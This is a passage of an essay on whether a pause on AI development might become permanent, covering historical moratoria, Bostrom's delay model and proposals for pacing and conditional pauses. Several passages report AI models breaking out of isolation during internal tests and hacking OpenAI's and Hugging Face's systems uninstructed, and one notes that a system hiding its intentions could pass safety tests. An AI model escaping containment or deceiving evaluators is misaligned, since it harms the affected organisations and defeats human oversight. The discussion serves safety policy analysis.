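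The United States never banned nuclear power, but Barnett points out that its capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, costs fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity, as they usually do with a new technology. Then regulations and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. Capacity also stalled because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and gas became cheap.

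AI Impacts also noticed that regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, get little credit for approving something that goes well, and aren't punished for rejecting something good. This weakens Bostrom's hope that a halt run by experts would end more easily, because an agency that decided when AI development could resume would face the same incentives. Its officials could avoid blame by asking for another study.

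The long American standstill may now be ending. Two new reactors in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Part of the motive is to power AI data centres. So a ban by regulation can end once enough powerful people want the technology, but this one took more than 30 years to end, and the country now has to rebuild the skills and supply chains it lost. AI would probably recover much faster, because chips would keep improving during a pause.

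### What the collections of cases can and cannot show

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people abandon or delay promising technologies more often than they remember. By his count, states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In England, people went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmills are the most worrying of these examples for anyone who shares Bostrom's fear, because no actual ban was needed to keep them out of use.

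Maas wrote to show that restraint might be possible if AI proved too dangerous. The same history supports the warning about overshoot, since people who can hold back a technology on purpose can also do it by mistake. He adds that historians probably undercount cases of restraint, because technologies that nobody built leave few records.

One of the three cases AI Impacts examined in more depth was geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that it is safe, which would itself require experiments. This is a real example of what Barnett expects for AI, where a ban prevents people from gathering the evidence that would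 end it.

The others were nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The group also lists 11 more possible cases, from airships to fracking, that it has not investigated. A separate project, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, spent two to five hours on each of six cases and found that protests had helped restrain several technologies.

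None of these collections shows what share of all moratoria become permanent. Barnett chose his examples to illustrate a distinction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if somebody gave up a valuable technology, so it leaves out cases where restraint failed. The collections also don't count how often governments extended a temporary halt. The table does this for seven halts that had a promised end, mostly Barnett's examples and closely related ones.

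| Halt | Promised end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | After a meeting in early 1975 | Scientists agreed to resume in February 1975 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | Collapsed after nearly three years |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | Still in place after 34 years |
| Cloning in California, 1997 | Five years | Permanent since 2002 |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | The reactors never restarted |
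| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Under one year | Lifted after three years and two months |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | 120 days | Replaced by a ban with no end date |

Only one of the seven bans and moratoria ended on schedule, and four are still in place in some form. This is enough to show that promised end dates often slip, but it is little help in estimating the odds that a new pause would become permanent. People remember the German moratorium because it never ended, while a halt that expired quietly would not have been written about. If 100 other halts had expired quietly, only 4 in 107, or less than 4%, would have become lasting.

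### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Commercial value best explains why some halts ended. Recombinant DNA could be used to make new medicines, and within two years of the letter companies had formed to sell them. Nobody stood to make much money from cloned babies or atmospheric tests. AI attracts far more investment than any of these technologies did, and AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture more of the value than nuclear companies could, since many of the benefits of nuclear power come as cleaner air for everyone. Maas found that states and companies more easily gave up technologies that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, but AI companies can sell each new model. Still, governments sometimes shut down profitable technologies. Germany closed profitable reactors and in 2021 agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

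The lasting halts also left people with a close substitute for what they gave up. The superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground after 1963, and American scientists could check their weapons without explosions after 1992. Germans could burn coal and gas and build wind farms instead of using nuclear power. Whether AI has such a substitute depends on what a government bans. A ban on superintelligence alone would let ordinary users keep their chatbots, so they would have little reason to complain. Rival armies would be harder to satisfy, because a weaker system would be a poor substitute if the other side might be building a superintelligence.

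Narrow bans do not all end quickly. The recombinant DNA halt covered two kinds of experiment and ended in months. The bans on cloning are just as narrow, and they last partly because so few people lose anything by them. A narrow AI pause would be easier to lift because regulators would have a specific question to answer, but fewer people would demand that they lift it.

The biologists benefited more from having one body that could end the halt and wanted to. The NIH paid for most of the research, so scientists followed its guidelines without any law requiring them to. AI has no such funder, because private companies pay for most of the work. A national regulator could take on the role, but it would have the lopsided incentives that AI Impacts describes. Ending an international pause would probably require several governments to agree, and in the early 1960s three governments could not agree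 on a few inspections a year.

AI has no taboo as strong as the one on cloning, and even a strong taboo can break quickly. Researchers avoided geoengineering for about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Bostrom fears that nobody would dare to be first to speak up for AI, but in geoengineering one respected scientist was enough to reopen research, though not to get experiments approved. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could work the same way on AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

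A ban on AI would need to be more complete than a ban in any of these cases. Nuclear power has stalled in Germany, Italy and the United States while France relies on it, and opponents of nuclear power still count each unbuilt plant as a gain. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so restraint that worked only as well as it has on nuclear power would not prevent the danger. It would not cause Bostrom's permafrost either, since one country that went ahead would end it for everyone.

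## How those who fear a permanent ban still argue for caution

Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that people should worry a little more about AI than they did, and that the worry should then stop growing. More concern makes a careless launch less likely but a permanent ban more likely, so beyond some point it does more harm than good. Bostrom does not locate that point in his 2026 paper, but he asks how long people who could launch superintelligence should wait while researchers make it safer, a narrower question that has a numerical answer.

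### How long people should wait

The simplest version of the model compared launching now with never launching. In the next version, Bostrom lets the launch come after any number of years, t. Before it, people face a constant yearly risk of death, m₀, of 1/40 (2.5%). After a successful launch the risk falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400 (about 0.07%). He adds p₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r, the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person alive today can expect to live this many more years:

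E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. The delay that makes the total as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

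Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and research halves this risk every year, so r is 0.693. The number in brackets is 0.2 × 0.718/0.0243, or about 5.9. Dividing its natural logarithm, 1.78, by 0.693 gives a best delay of about 2.6 years. By then the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

Each year of waiting gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. In the first year of the example, research lowers the risk from AI by ten percentage points, so waiting is well worth it. After 2.6 years, research lowers that risk by only about 2.3 points a year, so waiting longer is not worth it.

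The formula also bears on how a pause should end. At the best moment to launch, the remaining risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on the starting risk, p₀. Someone who starts from a risk of 80% should wait 4.6 years instead of 2.6, but should still launch when the risk reaches 3.4%. Optimists and pessimists who agree about the pace of safety research would therefore end the pause at the same level of risk, though on different dates.

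But the best time to launch depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the acceptable risk at launch rises to about 19%, which is why a 20% risk justified a wait of only eight months in the earlier example. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and need not last long when it is very fast. For a starting risk of 80%, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately if research achieves nothing, wait about 14 years if it cuts the risk by 1% or 10% a year, and wait about two years if it cuts the risk by 90% a year.

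In some versions of Bostrom's model, the best policy is close to a permanent ban. If people discount the future by 3% a year and research lowers the risk by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years when the risk starts at 50%, and 612 years when it starts at 80%. Nobody now alive would live to see the launch without some other breakthrough in medicine. By Bostrom's method, then, losing superintelligence is not always a mistake, even for the people who lose it.

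The model assumes a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.76% of the world's people die each year, because deaths are concentrated among the old. Over a wait of a few years, the model predicts about three times too many deaths. With 0.76% instead, the best delay in the example is about 4.3 years and the risk at launch is about 1%.

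### How much risk of a permanent ban is worth taking

The timing model assumes that a pause ends when it should. Bostrom fears that it may not. The calculation below uses his numbers to illustrate how much that fear should count, but it does not appear in his paper.

With a 20% risk that halves every year, launching at once gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years on average. The ideal pause gives them about 1,271, and never launching gives them 40. If q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, the pause is the better choice as long as

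1,271 × (1 − q) + 40 × q > 1,120

which means that q must be below 151/1,231, or about 12%. The same sum with other inputs gives very different limits.

| Risk of a launch today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Expected years if people launch at once | Expected years with the best delay | Highest worthwhile chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | 0.6 years | 1,330 | 1,334 | 0.3% |
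| 10% | Half | 1.6 years | 1,260 | 1,302 | 3% |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 1,120 | 1,271 | 12% |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 700 | 1,231 | 45% |
| 80% | Half | 4.6 years | 280 | 1,211 | 80% |
| 20% | A tenth | 0.7 years | 1,120 | 1,121 | 0.08% |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 24% |

People who think AI is fairly safe can accept a pause only if it is very unlikely to become permanent, while people who expect disaster can accept one that will probably never end. Matthew Barnett and Greg Colbourn could therefore agree on the odds of a permanent halt and still reach opposite conclusions about a pause, since Barnett expects most advanced AI to behave well and Colbourn expects extinction.

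The pace of research matters as much as the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20%, a pause is worth a one-in-eight chance of a permanent ban when research halves the danger each year, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance when research removes a tenth of it each year. Advocates of a pause therefore have to argue both that AI is dangerous and that people would use the time well.

Nobody knows q for any real pause, and it should include only the extra chance of a permanent ban that the pause creates, because a ban could also come without a pause. Nuclear accidents did much to turn people against nuclear power, and a serious AI accident could do the same to AI. If a short pause prevented that accident, it might make a permanent ban less likely. This is probably the best reason for someone who fears overshoot to support a pause, but it applies only if the pause is long enough to prevent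 the accident.

An impersonal view counts a permanent ban as nearly as bad as extinction and a few years' delay as almost harmless. On this view, people would wait until research had removed nearly all the risk. The highest chance of a permanent ban worth accepting is then close to 20% for a starting risk of 20% and close to 5% for a starting risk of 5%. These limits are far higher than the 0.3% in the table, and they are higher still for anyone who thinks humanity could do well without superintelligence. If such a future were half as good as the best one, the limit for a 20% risk would double to 40%.

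### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI is built, before its makers release it. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of somewhat slower progress, several years at the old pace, and very little after that.

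A month of waiting would add the most safety just after AGI becomes possible. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", where the harbor is the ability to build AGI and the berth is its full deployment. In many of his scenarios, people do best to speed up development to get the benefits sooner, and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In one scenario, the best launch date is 1.3 years away, though AGI would take five years to arrive if nobody hurried.

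He also adds tests to the model. The decision-makers begin with no idea how dangerous their system is, and consider seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% equally likely, which averages 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. Under this plan, most systems that do not start out very dangerous launch within a year or two. Someone who fears a permanent ban should want this kind of pause, because it has an exit condition from the start.

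The rule is only as reliable as the tests. In the model, a system with a 95% risk fails a test 95% of the time, but an AI that hid its intentions might pass nearly every test. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

The advice also assumes that a powerful system is safer before deployment than after, and events in 2026 put that in doubt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how undeployed models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch and thinks his conclusions would still hold if the process were more gradual. But if a powerful system can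 do great harm while its makers are still studying it, hurrying to build it so that they can study it is much riskier than his model allows.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent if the leading developer stops voluntarily and uses up some of its lead, more likely if a government imposes a moratorium, and most likely under an international prohibition. A voluntary pause needs no new regulator or police. If the evidence of danger is very strong, a competitor that catches up might agree to stop too, perhaps with some prompting from its government. But Bostrom could not tell which developer was ahead in early 2026.

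Judging by the table's figures, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, a three-month pause raises the average from 1,120 years to about 1,158. That gain is a quarter of what the ideal pause of 2.6 years would add. A three-month pause that is certain to end beats the ideal one if the ideal one has more than about a 9% chance of becoming permanent. The windfall would strengthen the case for the short pause, because most of the progress would come in the first months.

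Bostrom also worries that a government moratorium would exempt national security work. The exemption would move AI development from civilian laboratories to the armed forces, where there would be less openness and perhaps less skill at making AI safe, and it would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI.

An international ban could avoid that danger if it covered everyone and inspectors could verify compliance. If enforcement were loose, the work would continue in secret or in the states least willing to cooperate. Bostrom is more hopeful about a limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest computing centres were idle.

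Since competition keeps a company's pause short, somebody who thinks the world needs several years can get them only from governments.

Bostrom also sees risks in pausing, or calling for a pause, too early. If nothing seems to happen during the pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause, are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them. He grants that campaigns can do good even when they fail, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

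### A company pause that ended

OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 shows how a halt by a leading company can work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. The public learned of the restart later, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that the company had resumed training, tightened its security and cut training off from the internet.

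It was the company's second halt in three months. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for its latest models. The company was still holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones gave it more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI estimated that, among the new safeguards, monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

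These pauses ended, as Bostrom would predict, because each idle day hurt the company that imposed them and it needed nobody's permission to restart. They are weak evidence about a government's pause, which would differ in both respects. They are also weak evidence that company pauses last long enough, since OpenAI alone judged whether its condition had been met. At the rate of progress in the worked example, 11 days would lower a 20% risk to 19.6%. That understates the benefit if the time went into closing one particular security hole, but doing so is a much smaller job than making superintelligence safe.

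A government pause looked unlikely at the time. Condon reported that President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information about AI's dangers but had told journalists that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

### Pacing the frontier

In the second half of 2026, much of the argument for caution moved from pausing AI to "pacing" it. The term comes from a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that once AI does most AI research, systems may improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow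 this process, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing AI to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing it to not attaching a rocket engine, or at least being able to switch the engine off. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said most signatories had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave AI improving much faster than it does today. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes both and adds that most signatories want AI to go at least as fast as the letter's opponents want, because those opponents do not expect the explosive progress that the signatories want to avoid.

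Pacing has a clear attraction for anyone who fears a permanent ban. If work never stops, nobody has to take responsibility for restarting it, which is the step where Barnett and Bostrom expect a pause to get stuck. Pacing also fits Bostrom's advice to save the delay for the end, since the signatories want to be able to slow down at about the time AI begins to improve itself.

A speed limit on AI development can become tighter every year without anyone voting for a ban, as Barnett thinks happened to American nuclear power. A system that can slow every leading developer could also stop them all. Nobody has yet said how to measure the speed. In October OpenAI defined pacing as joint action by the companies, combined with government measures to change incentives, monitor progress and encourage international cooperation. It promised specific proposals soon.

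Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories admitted no single lab could risk dropping out of the race, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed the need to slow down with the White House. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed, arguing that the situation had become so dangerous that it was rational for even one lab to stop, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for the others. Mowshowitz did not think the situation was that dangerous yet, but he was less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

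Others want a much longer delay with an end date. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal by the AI Futures Project, published on 9 July, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group believes people can slow the technology but cannot prevent it. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who puts the risk of an immediate launch at 80% and expects research to cut it by a tenth each year should wait about 14 years.

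Noahpinion, an economics blog, wrote in August that the largest open question was whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI. Restricting only that would still allow chatbots, medical tools and scientific models to improve, so the public would lose far less than under a general halt.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause begins only if a specified event occurs, usually when a test finds that a model can do something dangerous and its makers have no adequate safeguard. Because the pause is tied to a particular danger, it comes with a condition for ending it. People can support it without agreeing on how close the danger is, since those who think it distant can expect that the pause will never be needed.

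Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, took this position in 2023, although he personally wanted much more caution. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers carried on much as they were. If it had been up to him, the world would have paused AI development at once, including work on better chips and algorithms, until people could see how to go a little further with negligible risk. Another pause might soon have followed. He thought such a series of pauses and small steps might reasonably last for decades.

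But he expected a real campaign to produce something worse, such as a pause in only some countries, or a ban on large training runs while chips and methods kept improving. So he backed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise in advance to stop if their models outgrow their safeguards. He had a personal stake, since he was married to Anthropic's president. Unlike Bostrom, he worried mainly that a pause would have gaps or end badly, and much less that it would never end.

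*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme for developers to pause together. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Companies then made such promises, and in 2026 politicians began pressing them to keep them. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures, and similar commitments that Meta and OpenAI had made in 2025. He told the companies it was time to honor them. On 7 August, shortly before the letter, OpenAI had decided that its new model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which it had promised to halt further development until strong safeguards were in place.

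The company responded by putting Astra under its strictest security rules and keeping many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard. Mowshowitz noted, however, that the company had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release the model soon. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, too, had taken steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents. The promises changed what the companies did but left them to decide how much had to stop and for how long. That discretion keeps a conditional pause from becoming permanent but may also keep it from doing enough.

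OpenAI has since proposed a stricter default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case is less demanding than the strict proof that Barnett thought nobody could give, but somebody would still have to decide what risk is acceptable, and work would stop by default whenever the argument fell short.

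### Licences and liability insurance

Barnett opposed an indefinite pause but supported some regulation. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He recommended policies that he thought would work better and have fewer drawbacks, including licences for developers and liability insurance.

Insurance would charge developers for the risks they create without stopping their work. An insurer that estimated a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion accident would have to charge about $100 million a year, and a developer could lower its premium by making its systems safer. Premiums would fall as evidence of safety accumulated, and no official would have to take the blame for permitting a restart. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It would work best against the smaller disasters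 that might set off a backlash.

A regulator can refuse to license a system that might kill everyone. But Barnett also sees overly strict licensing as one way an indefinite halt could happen, so his argument requires that careful developers be able to get licences.

He expects governments to do much of this without a campaign. In 2023 he predicted that every relevant country would regulate AI, monitor its training and use, and hold people liable for the harm they caused with it. He also predicted that public attention to AI would grow with its abilities until it exceeded attention to climate change and inflation. He agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that an AI which escaped control would mainly want freedom, perhaps the right to own property and choose its work. He would therefore put more effort into institutions that settle conflicts peacefully than into a worldwide police force.

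These measures suit someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the pause in the table is worth seeking only if its chance of becoming permanent is below one in 300, and licences and insurance look much safer. If the risk is 50% and research could halve it every year, the same person would have to accept a pause with a 40% chance of never ending.

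## How pause advocates have responded

### Most of them want superintelligence eventually

Most people who campaign for a halt agree with Bostrom that never building advanced AI would be a disaster. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, responded to the UnHerd interview by calling the risk of overshoot real but far smaller than the risk of undershoot. Mowshowitz quoted this response at length in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* and mostly agreed with it. Bensinger had already used stronger words than Bostrom's "tragic" in June 2022, when he wrote that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value.

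That judgement implies that launching AGI now could be better than never launching it, even at a very high risk. Suppose a world that never builds AGI is worth 5% of the best possible future. Launching now would then be better than never launching unless the risk of losing everything were above 95%. Bensinger rejects the choice between these two options, since he wants a long halt and then a careful launch. But on his own valuation, a permanent halt would forfeit nearly all the value it had protected.

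Mowshowitz is less gloomy about a world without AGI. He called it "far less tragic than everyone dying" and said that, if forced to choose, he would prefer it to going ahead under present conditions. He would accept some risk of extinction to avoid it, more than 2% but far less than 50%. Someone whose limit was 20% would value a world without AGI at 80% of the best one. Pause advocates therefore disagree widely about how bad a permanent ban would be, and those who think it would be worst have the most reason to care how a halt ends.

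Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop, make themselves more intelligent and only then try again. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to solve problems that defeat the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it more realistic to hand such problems to smarter people.

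Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, commits each country not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and is "of unlimited duration". The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change. In the notes, they point out that treaties without an end date do not always last. The 1947 trade agreement GATT gave way to the World Trade Organization, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019. They left out any plan for resuming AI development because getting countries to agree on one seemed "an extra difficult step".

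MIRI's researchers have since been more explicit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt of "potentially decades" and discusses ensuring that superintelligence, "when eventually developed", benefits humanity.

Waiting for smarter people could take a long time. If enhancement worked by selecting or editing embryos, the first enhanced researchers would start work about 25 years after the first births. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in the meantime. Methods that worked on adults might be faster. Editing embryos would also break a long-standing scientific taboo. Congress has renewed its block on trials of gene-edited embryos every year since 2015, so ending a lasting AI ban this way might require lifting that one first.

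### Whether a halt could last forever

Many pause advocates doubt that a permanent ban is likely. Bensinger thought society was far more likely to do too little about AI than too much. When people asked him to describe a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually described one in which it overreacts somewhat and takes far too long to build AGI, because good outcomes rarely come without mistakes. He considered such a delay a moderate misfortune. Oliver Habryka, one of the fiercest critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper, had much more sympathy for the fear that superintelligence never arrives than for the paper itself, but considered that outcome "quite unlikely".

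Among these replies, only Mowshowitz's gives a figure, a 1% to 10% chance of never building AGI. Even 10% is below the 12% chance of permanence at which, on one set of Bostrom's assumptions, an ideal pause would no longer be worthwhile. Mowshowitz thought Bensinger had overestimated Bostrom's worry. He attributed the remaining disagreement partly to Bensinger's views that AI is much harder to stop than Bostrom thinks and that the chance of catastrophe is very high. He also thought that Bostrom, as a philosopher, is used to thinking about permanent states, and that he worries more than Bensinger about other disasters happening during a wait.

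Mowshowitz also complained of "whiplash" from opponents of a pause, who told him that nobody could stop AI and that trying would only make things worse, and then that people could stop it rather easily, perhaps forever. He suspected that some switched between the two views as convenient. The complaint is fair against anyone who holds both, but Bostrom holds only a weak form of the second. Pause campaigners have a similar problem, because they have to believe that a worldwide halt is achievable but a permanent one is not.

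Those two beliefs are consistent if halts eventually end. If a halt has a 50% chance of ending in each decade, its chance of lasting a century is about 0.1%, and it is sure to end eventually. If people instead get used to the halt, and its chance of ending halves every decade, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, its chance of lasting a century is 29%, and its chance of lasting forever is almost the same. Mowshowitz, who doubts that cultures lock themselves into anything for very long, expects something like the first pattern, and Bostrom fears the second.

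Some of the best support for Bostrom's pattern comes from someone who favors a ban. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who proposed the "long reflection", argued for a moratorium on superintelligence in an interview recorded in July 2026. He thought a long-running moratorium might come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. He also thought analysts underrate moral change. A century ago, he said, intellectuals took it for granted that people would use genetics to improve the human race as soon as they could. Scientists can now do much of this, but hardly anyone does, because people stopped wanting to.

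Ord's main example of a norm worth building is a narrow one, that researchers should see it as deeply wrong to build AI systems whose reasoning people cannot read. This norm would not stop humanity from building superintelligence. But if campaigners built a norm against superintelligence itself in the same way, it would be very close to the stigma Bostrom warned about and would last for the same reasons.

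Other evidence suggests that a halt might break down. One researcher, who favours a slow, supervised build-up to superintelligence, helped run war games of an international halt and reported that the regime often collapsed. Scher and colleagues worry mainly that their agreement would end too soon, because of countries that stay outside it or secret state projects. They think leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman argued that governments would sooner give up a pause than accept a police state to keep it.

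Bostrom and his critics often discuss concern about AI as if it had a single correct level. Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, expected society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that help little while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the better aimed the response is, the less alarm people need to get the necessary precautions. Bostrom had compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can steer finely. Mowshowitz shared the worry, but wrote that if a wrecking ball is all people have, they "do not have the option to not swing it".

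Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has responded to a different worry, that society may get only one chance to pause and should save it for later. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, argued that a pause would achieve much more later, when more is at stake, and that pausing early might use up the willingness to stop. Elmore replied that pausing becomes more popular as people grow familiar with the idea, and that anyone who ever wants a pause has to start asking now, because campaigners cannot time public demands. This is a reasonable defence of campaigning early, but if campaigners cannot time the growth of public support, they probably cannot stop it at Bostrom's optimal level either.

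### A ban can be repealed and extinction cannot

The most common reply to Bostrom is that later governments could repeal a mistaken ban on AI, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake if companies built a superintelligence that killed everyone. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that people would have a thousand years to put things right if restrictions went too far.

Bostrom had addressed this in the interview, where he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for a thousand years. Whether his answer works depends on s, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation for good, and h, the yearly chance that people lift the ban. If both stay constant, the disaster comes before the repeal with probability s/(s + h). The table gives this probability for illustrative values of s and h.

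| Yearly risk from other dangers | Ban lasts 50 years on average | Ban lasts 200 years on average | Ban lasts 1,000 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

Ord's own estimates suggest a figure near the middle row. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six and the risk from AI at about one in ten. That leaves a little under 0.1% a year from other causes.

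Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of human extinction each year, that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk, and that a successful launch ends the other dangers. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, a ban averaging 50 years is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI below about 16%. A ban averaging 200 years has to cut that risk below 4%. A ban averaging 1,000 years is not worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving until the ban ends. Someone who puts the risk of launching today at 80% would still prefer the 1,000-year ban if the risk from AI fell below 60% by the end.

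The reversibility argument holds if people are likely to lift the ban within a few generations, or for anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It fails if the ban grows harder to lift as it ages, other dangers are substantial, and the risk from AI is moderate. The disagreement is mostly about h, which nobody has estimated well.

Some of Bostrom's critics also think he overstates s. Habryka expects that without AI, humanity would soon develop much safer technologies that would make it far better at governing itself. Another participant in the same discussion, whose main concern is preventing suffering, thought that people would rebuild after a collapse and that a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would eventually fall. If both are right, very few disasters are permanent, and concern for the long-run future gives little reason to hurry.

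People alive now still have reason to hurry, because repealing a ban would not help those who died under it. Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. About as many people die from all causes in 16 months. If every death counts the same and a successful launch would prevent nearly all of them, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months, and cutting it by 20 points justifies about 26 years. This reasoning cannot justify a delay of several centuries, because nobody alive now would be left to benefit.

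### What would end the halt

Campaigners often answer the fear of a permanent ban by saying that the halt they want would have conditions for ending it. PauseAI asks for a halt to training the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

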